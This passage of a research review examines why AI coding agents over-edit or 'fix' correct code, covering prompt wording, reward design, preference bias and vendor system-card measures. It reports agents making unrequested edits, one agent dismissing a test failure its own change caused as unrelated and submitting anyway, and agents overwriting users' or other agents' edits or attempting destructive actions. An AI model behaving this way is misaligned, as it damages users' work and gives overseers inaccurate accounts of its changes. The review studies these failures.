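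Better instructions only partly prevented this. Explicitly asking for the code to be deleted rather than worked around changed each of the five models' success rates by at most 2.5 percentage points, up or down. Marking the exact lines to remove raised all five rates, by 6.5 to 31.5 points. Even then, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5 percent of the tasks, mostly because it deleted code beyond the marked lines or added new code. The researchers did not examine whether the code it wrongly deleted was less common than the code it left alone.

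## Experiments in which models judge code that is already correct

An agent that "fixes" correct code may first have judged it faulty. Researchers can test that judgement separately by showing a model a requirement and a program that satisfies it, then asking whether the program is correct. Since the program is always correct, any "no" is a *false rejection*.

### The same code under three prompts

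In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) asked models to judge more than 700 correct Python solutions from three public collections. HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming exercises, and QuixBugs contains a few dozen classic algorithms. The shortest prompt asked only for a verdict. A longer one also asked for an explanation, and the full prompt asked the model to explain any fault and correct it.

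With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6 percent of the correct HumanEval solutions. The rate rose to 78.0 percent when the prompt asked for an explanation and to 89.0 percent when it also asked for a fix. The increases were smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 22.0 to 33.0 percent) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (from 40.9 to 47.0 percent).

This study included no faulty code, so a model that approved everything would have got a perfect score. Jin and Chen (2026) paired each correct solution with a faulty version and tested five models. The table shows the results for HumanEval.

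| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted: verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
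| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

The full prompt led to more false rejections than the shortest one for every model on all three collections. Asking for a fix had a more consistent effect than asking for an explanation. Asking for an explanation alone raised the false rejection rate in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and collection and lowered it in 6. Asking for a fix as well raised the rate further in 12 of the 15. The three exceptions were all Llama, which already rejected nearly nine in ten correct programs.

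Jin and Chen suggest that longer prompts make models audit the code more deeply. But the prompts asked for the verdict before any explanation or fix, so the mention of a fix was apparently enough to change the verdict.

The code was the same under every prompt, so its rarity can't explain the increase. Some overcorrection therefore comes from prompts that imply a defect. Rarity might still help explain which programs a model rejects under any one prompt.

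The exact rates are unreliable. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval with the shortest prompt was 47.6 percent in the 2025 paper and 26.2 percent in the 2026 paper, although both describe the prompt similarly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate with the full prompt was 36 percent in the main experiment and 46 percent in a later run in the same study. Differences of a few points between models or prompts therefore mean little, but GPT-4o's rise of 47 points is too large to dismiss.

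### Fewer missed bugs, many more false alarms

Asking the model for more does catch some additional bugs. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty programs with the shortest prompt and almost none with the full prompt. But the full prompt also increased the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451, or about 14 extra false alarms for each additional bug caught.

The trade-off would be worse in a real project, because half of the programs in this test were faulty and a real project would have a smaller share. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected faulty programs 3.7 times as often as correct ones with the shortest prompt, but only 1.4 times as often with the full prompt. By the Bayesian reasoning set out earlier, a rejection under the full prompt should barely change the estimate that the code is wrong, so it gives an agent almost no evidence for an edit.

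Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code by their main complaint. In 48.2 percent, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example that would show it. Another 14.1 percent were based on a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13.2 percent on a supposed mistake at a boundary, such as `<` in place of `<=`, and 11.7 percent on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style were rare.

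The complaints about boundary mistakes are the most relevant to the claim about training data. Jin and Chen suggest that models may conclude that code contains a boundary mistake just because such mistakes are common in real code. Models could have learned this from bug-fix commits, but they didn't test where it came from. GPT-4o's verdict also contradicted its explanation in 61 answers. In 93 percent of those, it rejected the code even though its explanation supported it, so misunderstanding the code is a poor explanation for these few cases.

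### Two ways to check a rejection

Jin and Chen (2025) tried to reduce false rejection with a two-phase prompt. The model first lists what the program must do to meet the requirement, including how it should handle unusual inputs. It then checks the code against each item, marks the item as satisfied or not, and bases its verdict on the list. This is meant to stop the model from inventing requirements once it starts looking for faults.

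This prompt reduced GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval from 47.6 percent with the shortest prompt to 28.0 percent, but raised them on MBPP from 36.3 to 51.7 percent. Another prompt asked the model to describe what the program should do, describe separately what it does, and compare the two. It lowered GPT-4o's false rejections to 14.6 percent on HumanEval and 31.1 percent on MBPP. The paper presents both prompts as improvements for every model and collection, but each improved results in only seven of nine combinations. The study included no faulty programs, so it can't show whether these prompts let more bugs through.

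The remedy in the 2026 study runs the code. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, a filter runs both versions on the collection's own tests and on additional tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. The results determine the final verdict:

| Original program | Proposed fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept the original |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original |
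| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Return to the collection's own tests and ask the model again, up to twice |

Averaged over the five models, the filter reduced the rate at which correct programs were rejected from 54.8 to 16.3 percent on HumanEval and from 69.0 to 28.9 percent on MBPP. With the filter, the models accepted only slightly more faulty programs. GPT-4o, for example, went from accepting no faulty HumanEval programs to accepting 1.8 percent.

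These results overstate the benefit for a developer whose project has few tests, because the collection's own tests are close to an answer key. The correct programs should pass those tests by design, so many of the remaining false rejections probably occurred because GPT-4o's additional tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the requirement.

The filter helps deliberate code most by keeping the original when both versions behave the same. If a model rejected `same_tag` and proposed `return a == b`, the filter would keep the loop, even though it would not detect the timing leak in the replacement. It would not protect deliberate code if the additional tests repeated the model's mistake about what the code should do.

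### Reports of bugs that no longer exist

Wording has a similar effect on agents that edit whole projects. Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents 200 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified after applying the developers' fixes, so the right response was to leave the program's code alone. The agents could edit tests and comments without penalty, but they changed other code in 35 to 65 percent of cases, depending on the model and agent software.

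The researchers then varied the prompt for two models. The table shows how often each correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug did not help by itself. With that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged in 79.5 percent of runs that the bug was already fixed, but it left the code alone in only 65.5 percent. So in at least 14 percent of runs, it edited the code even though it had recognised that the bug was gone. Those edits are over-editing, but they are overcorrection only if the agent mistook something else for an error. Increasing GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort made no significant difference.

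Permission to leave code unchanged also made GPT-5.4 mini miss more needed fixes. In 150 further tasks, the project contained a failed attempt at a fix and still needed work. The model wrongly left the code alone in 77.3 percent of these tasks when given only the bug report, and in 93.6 percent when the prompt said that making no change was acceptable. As with the models that judged short programs, the wording mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another.

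### A review comment that led to a regression

A request to improve correct code can also come from another model. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes the AI company's own test, in which one agent wrote patches for tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a second reviewed them and a third acted on the review comments.

In one of them, Claude Opus correctly repaired the way the browser qutebrowser reads colours. The reviewer's only complaint was that the patch lacked tests. Claude Sonnet, the weaker model, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which nobody had asked for. An existing test then failed. Sonnet described the failure as unrelated to its changes and submitted the code.

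To see how often this happens, Imbue had the reviewer examine 15 tasks that the first agent had fully solved. It raised issues in eight, six of which were requests for tests. After the third agent acted on the comments, one of the 15 solutions was worse.

Longer comments led to larger edits. Across 64 trials on 16 tasks, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when it received the reviewer's full reasoning and 19 when it received a summary. Opus changed an average of 11 lines with the full reasoning and 9 with the summary. On one task in Ansible, a tool for managing servers, Sonnet changed four lines after reading the summary, and the code passed the same 16 of 17 tests as before. After reading the full reasoning, Sonnet changed 113 lines across eight files, and the code passed only eight tests.

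The original instruction was to "fix the issues identified". Imbue also tried softer versions, such as asking the agent to address an issue only when it was confident the fix was correct. The softer versions reduced Sonnet's unrequested changes and eliminated its worst regressions, while Opus behaved much as before. Imbue doesn't give regression rates for each wording. The mean score across the wider test did not change significantly, because most scores stayed the same and review improved some patches. The experiment is therefore better evidence that this failure occurs than of how often it occurs.

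Nothing suggests that Opus's rounding code was unusual. Lack of ability could also explain the difference between the two models, since the weaker one couldn't connect its own edit to the failing test.

### Unusual and ordinary solutions

The reference solutions in HumanEval and MBPP are mostly short, conventional code, and both collections have been public for years. Every model in the 2026 study still rejected at least a quarter of these solutions, which should be among the least likely to be rejected if familiarity helps. False rejection clearly doesn't require rare code. No study appears to have directly compared common and rare correct solutions to see whether rarity makes false rejection more likely, although two come close.

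Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, replaced the variable names in programming-contest solutions with random strings of 24 letters. In the main results, which covered four models and four languages, acceptance of correct code rose in 12 of 16 combinations, by up to 9.1 percentage points. The models also tended to accept more of the wrong programs. A general distrust of odd-looking code should have made the models reject more of the correct programs, so this result counts against it, though strange names are not the same as rare constructs.

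Comments affected the models' judgements more than names did. When Moon and colleagues added comments that misdescribed the task, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python programs fell from 84.7 to 60.5 percent. Adding the comment "correct code" raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of correct programs from 64.2 to 82.8 percent, but the model then caught fewer wrong programs. Text in the file can evidently change a model's judgement a lot, whether or not the text is true. An accurate comment above the loop in `same_tag` would probably help protect the loop from a mistaken fix.

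In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo had accepted and rewrote them without changing what they did, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. The model rejected 21 percent of the rewritten Java functions and 36 percent of the Python ones, though it was far more likely to reject versions with an inserted bug. Because the researchers used only functions that the model had already accepted, some rejections would be likely after any change, including one that made the code more ordinary.

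They also found that models underrated human-written code, and suggested that such code may seem less natural to a model than code from other models. Their measure subtracts the test result from the model's verdict. All the human code passed its tests, so its score could only be zero or negative, which makes the comparison with model-written code unfair. Their other figures allow a fairer comparison. GPT-4-turbo accepted 53 percent of the human-written Java functions but 72 percent of all correct Java functions, so it must have accepted correct model-written code more often. That fits a preference for familiar code, but it would also happen if the models had mostly solved the easier problems, since the human solutions covered every problem.

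A direct test would have a model judge matched pairs of correct solutions, one common and one rare, under a neutral prompt and under an instruction to fix the code. It would also need a faulty version of each solution, to distinguish a bias against rare code from difficulty interpreting it. A biased model should reject rare code more often than common code, whether it is right or wrong, while a model that has difficulty interpreting rare code should also accept more of the faulty rare solutions.

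## How training rewards change the size of edits

A prompt that mentions a fix can make a model more likely to treat correct code as wrong, but models given the same prompt still behave very differently. Differences in post-training are a likely reason GPT-5.5 over-edits so much more than Claude Opus 4.7. Experiments on small open models show that reinforcement learning with a correctness-only reward can make edits much larger, while other kinds of post-training make them smaller. The experiments did not measure whether the larger edits replace rare code with common code, which the third link of the claim predicts.

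### What a reward can encourage

A reward based only on correctness gives an agent the same score whether it only adds a log line or also replaces the loop in `same_tag`, as long as the tests pass. A reward that also gave credit for extra fixes, such as tidying nearby code, would score the larger edit higher. Tests can also favour larger edits unintentionally. If hidden tests include an empty input that isn't mentioned in the request, attempts with unrequested input checks will pass more often, and training will reinforce those checks.

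In preference training, people compare two answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. If they choose `return a == b` because it looks more familiar, training will favour the familiar version.

Rewarding extra fixes should increase all kinds of edits. A preference for familiar code should push edits toward common forms, possibly without making them larger. Most of the evidence on edit size concerns rewards based only on correctness.

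### Training that rewards only correct repairs

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3 and 7 billion weights, to repair short programs. They created the training data by having a model insert subtle bugs into correct solutions, which produced 10,242 faulty Python programs from 2,869 LeetCode exercises. They did the same for Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware.

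They used *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight repairs of the same program, and each gets a reward `R` of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group:

`advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation`

Training makes every token of a repair more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting from its starting point, but this penalty had very little weight.

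This reward can favour large edits even though it does not depend on their size. Suppose four of the eight attempts patch the faulty line and two of those pass, while the other four rewrite the function and three pass. The mean reward is 5/8, so each success has an advantage of about 0.77 and each failure about −1.29. The advantages add up to −1.03 for the patches and 1.03 for the rewrites. Training therefore shifts the model toward rewriting, but only because rewrites passed slightly more often. If patches had passed more often, the same reward would have favoured smaller edits.

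Edits grew in the experiment by Ke and colleagues, who measured an edit's size as the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the faulty program. *pass@1* is the share of attempts that pass the tests, and *fix_1@1* is the share that pass with an edit no larger than the reference fix. They tested the Python models on the 164 faulty functions from *OctoPack* and the Verilog models on 352 programs with inserted bugs, with 20 attempts at each. The last column below is fix_1@1 divided by pass@1, which is the share of correct repairs that were also small.

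| Model and language | Training | pass@1 | fix_1@1 | Small share of correct repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | None | 86.28% | 60.67% | 70% |
| 7B, Python | Correctness-only reward | 89.82% | 47.44% | 53% |
| 7B, Python | Edit-aware reward | 91.19% | 81.62% | 90% |
| 3B, Python | None | 53.78% | 33.72% | 63% |
| 3B, Python | Correctness-only reward | 80.52% | 34.27% | 43% |
| 3B, Python | Edit-aware reward | 79.05% | 67.96% | 86% |
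| 7B, Verilog | None | 57.36% | 36.70% | 64% |
| 7B, Verilog | Correctness-only reward | 68.37% | 8.49% | 12% |
| 7B, Verilog | Edit-aware reward | 68.66% | 68.11% | 99% |
| 3B, Verilog | None | 45.91% | 34.08% | 74% |
| 3B, Verilog | Correctness-only reward | 47.90% | 18.55% | 39% |
| 3B, Verilog | Edit-aware reward | 52.64% | 37.40% | 71% |

With the correctness-only reward, both models repaired more bugs in both languages. Edits grew even for the 3B model on Python, although its rate of small correct repairs (fix_1@1) rose by half a percentage point. Its rate of all correct repairs rose by 27 points, so the share that were small fell from 63 to 43 percent.

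Along with that fall, the 7B model stopped making some of the small repairs it used to make. Its fix_1@1 fell by 13 points on Python and 28 on Verilog, which wouldn't have happened if it had only learned to repair harder bugs by rewriting code while still patching the easy ones. The strict size limit doesn't explain the drop either, because the score also fell when the limit was twice the size of the reference fix, from 71.5 to 60.9 percent on Python and from 49.0 to 23.9 percent on Verilog.

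The model also copied less of the old code after correctness-only training. Software can speed up generation by proposing several tokens at a time from the old code, which the model then accepts or rejects. After the training, the share of proposed tokens it accepted fell from 50 to 26 percent on Verilog and from 58 to 48 percent on Python.

The tendency to rewrite also carried over between languages. When the researchers trained a model on Python repairs and tested it on Verilog, its fix_1@1 fell from 36.4 to 10.9 percent and its pass@1 from 57.1 to 48.8 percent. The model can't have learned common Verilog patterns from Python exercises, so it probably learned to rewrite code in general. But when a model rewrites Verilog code, its prior for that language still influences what it writes.

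One of the paper's examples resembles the complaint about coding agents. A function receives a number as text and should round it to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The faulty version had the two directions the wrong way round, and changing two lines would have repaired it. After correctness-only training, the model replaced the function's careful handling of text with plainer arithmetic:

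```python
num = float(value)
if num - math.floor(num) == 0.5:
    return math.ceil(num)
elif math.ceil(num) - num == 0.5:
    return math.floor(num)
else:
    return round(num)
```

This turns −14.5 into −14, because −14.5 meets the first condition and the code never checks the second. The model probably replaced an unusual approach with a more conventional one. But the researchers chose this case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often training has that effect.

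### Rewards that penalise large edits

Ke and colleagues then changed the reward for correct repairs and left it at 0 for incorrect ones:

`R = 1 − T × β × P`

`P = σ((D − mean D) / standard deviation of D)`

Here `D` is the size of the edit, and its mean and standard deviation come from the correct repairs in the group. The function `σ` increases with its input and always gives a value between 0 and 1, so `P` is larger for larger edits. `T` switches the penalty on only when enough of the group passes, so that the model doesn't learn to make small edits before it can repair the bug. In the main Python experiment with the 7B model, at least 80 percent of the group had to pass, and `β`, the strength of the penalty, was 0.05.

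With these settings, a correct repair of average size gets a reward of 0.975, one a standard deviation larger gets 0.963, and one a standard deviation smaller gets 0.987. If all eight repairs in a group pass, a correctness-only reward gives them the same score, and the model learns nothing from the group. With the penalty, their rewards differ only by size. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so these small differences affect training as much as large ones would.

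The 7B model's fix_1@1 rose to 81.6 percent on Python and 68.1 percent on Verilog. The model also repaired slightly more bugs than with the correctness-only reward, so the gain in correctness had not required the extra rewriting. The benefit was smallest for the 3B model on Verilog, where the small share of correct repairs ended up just below that of the untrained model. Strengthening the penalty by raising `β` to 0.25 lowered the 7B model's pass@1 on Python from 91.2 to 88.8 percent.

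Zhu and colleagues gave each passing repair a reward of 0.1 minus its excess, and each failed repair −0.2. A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a failure. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small model from Alibaba, on 4,141 Python programs with inserted bugs and tested it on 20 kinds of bug that the training programs didn't contain. With this reward, 78.2 percent of the repairs passed and the excess averaged 0.050. With a correctness-only reward, 73.5 percent passed and the excess averaged 0.189.

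This comparison shows that the penalty worked, but not whether correctness-only training had enlarged the edits, because the paper gives no figure for the untrained model on the same test. On a similar test with one bug per program, the untrained model's excess was 0.089. Correctness-only training may have roughly doubled the excess, but the difference between the tests could account for some of the increase.

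The training seems to have changed how the model tends to edit rather than taught it a new skill. Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The largest added set reduced the excess to 0.051, almost as much as training the whole model did. The effect also transferred to real Java bugs from Defects4J, where full training cut the 4B model's excess from 0.114 to 0.060 while its success rate stayed near 7 percent.

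Zhong and colleagues tried a different reward with Olmo3 7B, the model that renamed `tmp_dir` for no reason. They trained it on 355 edits to code written by Qwen3.5 and multiplied two scores:

`reward = similarity × execution`

`similarity = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D_model / D_developer)`

For each edit, `D` equals (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1). The execution score gives 0.2 if the project builds, up to 0.4 for tests that the old code already passed, and up to 0.4 for tests of the new behaviour.

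An edit that is as large as the developer's and passes every test scores about 0.75. Doing nothing gives a similarity close to 1 and scores about 0.6 if the project still builds and the old tests pass. An edit that passes every test scores less than this once its `D` is about twice the developer's, which takes about 40 percent more characters and lines. Doing nothing can therefore earn a higher reward than a correct but somewhat bulky edit.

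This may explain a side effect that Zhong and colleagues observed. The trained model returned the code unchanged in 20 percent of the tasks, and in one case it failed to carry a renamed error type through a function, apparently because the change was too minor. Its edit scores fell by about half or more across all tasks. The drop was usually smaller on tasks where both the trained and untrained models passed every test, for example from 0.31 to 0.22 on Qwen3.5's code. After training, the model's success rate rose on the other four models' code but fell from 24.1 to 20.3 percent on its own.

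A size penalty would discourage an agent from replacing the loop in `same_tag`, because doing so changes several lines. It would do little to stop the change from 13 to 12 in cron-utils, which replaces a single token. These rewards therefore address over-editing better than overcorrection.

### Supervised training can shrink edits too

Developers also train models on examples of good answers, without using a reward. Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of teaching the same 4B model to make small repairs. The first was ordinary supervised training on the minimal patches. The second, *rejection sampling*, used the smallest of the model's own passing repairs as examples. The third, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), used pairs of passing repairs and trained the model to prefer the smaller one. The fourth was the reinforcement learning described above. The last column of the table gives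 scores on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems used to measure general coding ability. Before any of this training, the model scored 32.6 percent.

| Training | Passed, familiar kinds of bug | Passed, new kinds of bug | Excess, new kinds of bug | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
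| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The supervised model repaired almost all the familiar kinds of bug but fewer than half of the new ones. It seems to have learned to reverse particular mistakes rather than to edit sparingly. The tiny amount of excess editing on the new bugs is misleading, because that figure includes only the repairs that passed.

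A model with this habit might "repair" correct code that resembles one of its training bugs. For example, some of the inserted bugs shifted a number by one, so the model might change a deliberate limit of 13 months to 12. The benchmark can't be used to test this, because Zhu and colleagues kept only programs that failed their tests.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) got better results from supervised training in *PAFT*. They trained three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on 1,535 pairs of faulty and corrected programs from a collection made for programming tutors. They then tested the models on Defects4J and a Java version of HumanEval. Ordinary supervised training reduced the average edit distance of successful repairs for all three models on both test sets. For example, Qwen3-8B's average on Defects4J fell from 191 to 102 characters. Each version of a model repaired a different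 set of bugs, but that seems unlikely to explain reductions of 20 to 70 percent in every case.

These results show that post-training does not always make edits larger. They also make it harder to blame over-editing on training with bug fixes, though Yang and colleagues found an exception. In patches from RepairLLaMA, the specialised model that had left the cron-utils limits alone, 35 percent of lines also appeared in the old code, compared with 71 percent for a DeepSeek-Coder model that had not been trained on fixes. Training on fixes can evidently make edits larger or smaller, depending on the model, the examples and the format of the answer.

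The method that gives *PAFT* its name teaches the model to copy. It compares the faulty program with the corrected one, finds the tokens they share, and counts mistakes on those tokens twice in training:

`loss = Σ w × (−log P(token)) / Σ w`

The weight `w` is 2 for a shared token and 1 for any other. If the frequency prior makes rare code harder to copy, this training should help rare code most. A token that the model already copies with a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.014 bits to the loss before weighting, while one that it copies with a probability of 0.5 adds 1 bit. Most of the loss therefore comes from tokens that the model was inclined to change. Yang and colleagues didn't measure rare and common code separately, so the greater benefit to rare code is only a prediction.

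On Defects4J, the full method raised DeepSeek-Coder's success rate from 6.1 percent with ordinary supervised training to 10.1 percent and reduced its average edit from 93.5 to 80.7 characters. The method also changed the order of the training examples and trained the model on the prompt text. With those changes in place, doubling the weight of shared tokens reduced the average edit from 111.2 to 80.7 characters. Quadrupling the weight reduced it only to 106.9 characters, perhaps because the model then learned too little about the tokens that had to change.

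In one Defects4J bug, a loop stopped early because a programmer had written `break` instead of `continue`. The untrained model rewrote the surrounding condition, moved a statement and failed the tests. After ordinary supervised training, it replaced `break` with `continue` but also added a check for empty values. After training with the copying method, it changed only that word.

All these experiments used models with at most 14 billion weights, and in most tasks the model wrote out a single function again in full. Ke and colleagues point out that models working on whole files or projects typically write a patch instead, which already favours smaller edits. Companies may also train their commercial agents with a penalty for larger edits, which could be one reason Claude Opus 4.7 changes so little.

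### Larger edits and more familiar ones

A model can make an edit larger but no more conventional by adding elaborate input checks, or more conventional but no larger by replacing a rare call with a common one. If post-training makes models favour common patterns more strongly, it should change what they write as well as how much. Most of the best evidence for this comes from outside programming.

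In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that people who compare answers systematically favour familiar text. They call this *typicality bias* and argue that its presence in preference data is a major reason why models give less varied answers after post-training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes the bias more exactly, as a tendency to favour answers that a model already gave a higher probability before preference training, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the bias, because a reward that perfectly predicted people's choices would include it.

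A small bias can have a large effect. A common form of preference training rewards answers that people like and penalises the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. Its ideal result is:

`P_after ∝ P_before × exp(reward / b)`

Here `b` is the strength of the penalty. Suppose familiarity adds `a × log P_before` to the reward. For two equally good answers, this gives:

`P_after ∝ P_before^(1 + a/b)`

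If `a` equals `b`, the exponent is 2, so odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the familiar answer become 81 to 1. Lowering the temperature has the same mathematical effect.

This bias could also protect deliberate code, because the starting probabilities depend on the file as well as on the training data. If the file contains the timing-safe loop and the model would have kept it 90 percent of the time, by the same calculation the bias raises that to almost 99 percent. The bias makes replacement more likely only if the model was already more likely to replace the loop than to keep it, so in this account the third link of the claim depends on the second.

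People's choices could do harm more directly, because someone comparing two patches may look only at the new code and choose the one that seems more normal, without asking why the old code was odd. Preference data on choices between keeping and replacing an unusual line would show how often this happens.

Post-training does not always reduce variety either. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, some model families lose most of their variety in supervised training and others in preference training, and some models give answers that are too varied. By contrast, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one more than 94 percent of the time. The paper links this to post-training for instruction following. Its tests gave the models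 no reason to prefer any option, whereas a coding agent has a file that should influence its choice.

The closest evidence from programming is that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained partly on human preferences, did worse than GPT-3 on the name-swap test. This is one comparison between old models, and it involved choosing code rather than editing it.

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's behaviour without any preference data. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion weights on known mixtures of mathematical text, then trained them with reinforcement learning, which amplified one pattern from pretraining and suppressed the others. A similar process could strengthen a common coding pattern. But if the reward depends on correct answers, training should favour the pattern that succeeds most often, which may not be the most common one.

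The results from Ke and colleagues show a similar narrowing in code. Before training, the 7B model produced a small, correct Python repair in 61 percent of single attempts, and within ten attempts for 74 percent of the bugs. After correctness-only training, the figures were 47 and 49 percent. Extra attempts hardly helped any more, presumably because the model approached each bug much the same way each time. After edit-aware training, the figures were 82 and 84 percent. This training also left little variety, but it strengthened the habit of making small repairs, largely because of the different reward.

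The surviving habit may come from post-training data rather than common public code. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a model's repeated stories about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A coding model could similarly learn a favourite pattern from a few thousand post-training examples, even if the pattern is unusual in public repositories.

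The models that Ke and colleagues trained could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could use a model trained only on public code to calculate how probable the lines are before and after each model's needless edits. If correctness-only training strengthens the pull toward common patterns, the trained model's edits should raise that probability more than the untrained model's do. If the edits are only more numerous, training has made over-editing worse without strengthening that pull.

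## Reports from coding agents in use

Training can also reward an agent for leaving code alone. While developing GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, OpenAI observed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. It therefore added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning that made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

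Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, compared four models on three measures. Higher scores are better.

| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Preserves the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Reverts perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

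The last two measures come from long tasks in which an agent has to undo its own changes without undoing the user's. Despite the new reward, GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on both than the previous model, so what it had learned did not carry over to this kind of clean-up. OpenAI then trained its agents on the clean-up directly, and GPT-5.5 did much better.

GPT-5.5 was also among the models that over-edited most in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. A model's tendency to protect a user's recent edits seems to be separate from its tendency to keep its own edits small.

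OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at not overwriting a user's changes. It scored 0.83, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary prompts and dropped them for GPT-5.6, which may account for some of the difference. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, both models scored 0.44. The card also reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

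These scores measure whether an agent respects changes that a user has just made. They don't distinguish unusual code from ordinary code, and an agent may not be as careful to preserve an odd line that has been in a file for ten years.

### When users and agents edit the same code

Users often change code while an agent is working on it. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59.0 percent of the logged coding sessions in a public collection, which is described in *SWE-chat* (2026). The collection covered 205 repositories at its first release and 707 by September 2026. At the first release, 85 percent of its sessions came from Claude Code, so the 59.0 percent figure mostly reflects how people use one product.

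Tan and colleagues then tested how nine models respond to such changes, using 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For nearly every task, a separate agent wrote a plausible edit that conflicted with the correct solution. The edits averaged seven lines. When the tested agent opened the relevant code, the software applied the edit and sent a message attributing it to the user. This could happen up to three times per task.

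The share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. Edits compatible with the task had almost no effect, so interruption alone does not explain the drop. The table shows six of the models. Its last column covers only tasks that a model solved alone but failed after the conflicting edits.

| Model | Solved alone | Solved with conflicting edits | Failures in which it changed the user's code |
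|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 52.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 49.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 18.0% |

Most models failed by deferring to the user. Across all nine models, the final code still contained the user's conflicting behaviour in 63.3 percent of these failures and an incorrect replacement in another 13.9 percent. The models that challenged the user's code more often tended to lose less. In a separate sample that included successes, GPT-5.5 removed or replaced the last user edit in 90 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 80 percent.

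Overriding the user was the right response here, because every conflicting edit was designed to be wrong. The results therefore count against the idea that agents generally overwrite whatever conflicts with their expectations. They are less reassuring about the two strongest models, because the test can't show why an agent overrode an edit. An agent that worked out that the edit was wrong would score well, but so would one that overrode it only because it looked wrong, and that second agent would also override edits that are odd but correct. Testing agents on edits that look wrong but are necessary would distinguish the two.

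Agents also misjudge code written by other agents. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), several agents took turns on one project, each with its own requirement. The researchers counted an overwrite whenever an agent removed at least half of the lines that the previous agent had just added. There were more overwrites when agents could see the edit history, although the researchers had expected fewer. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task.

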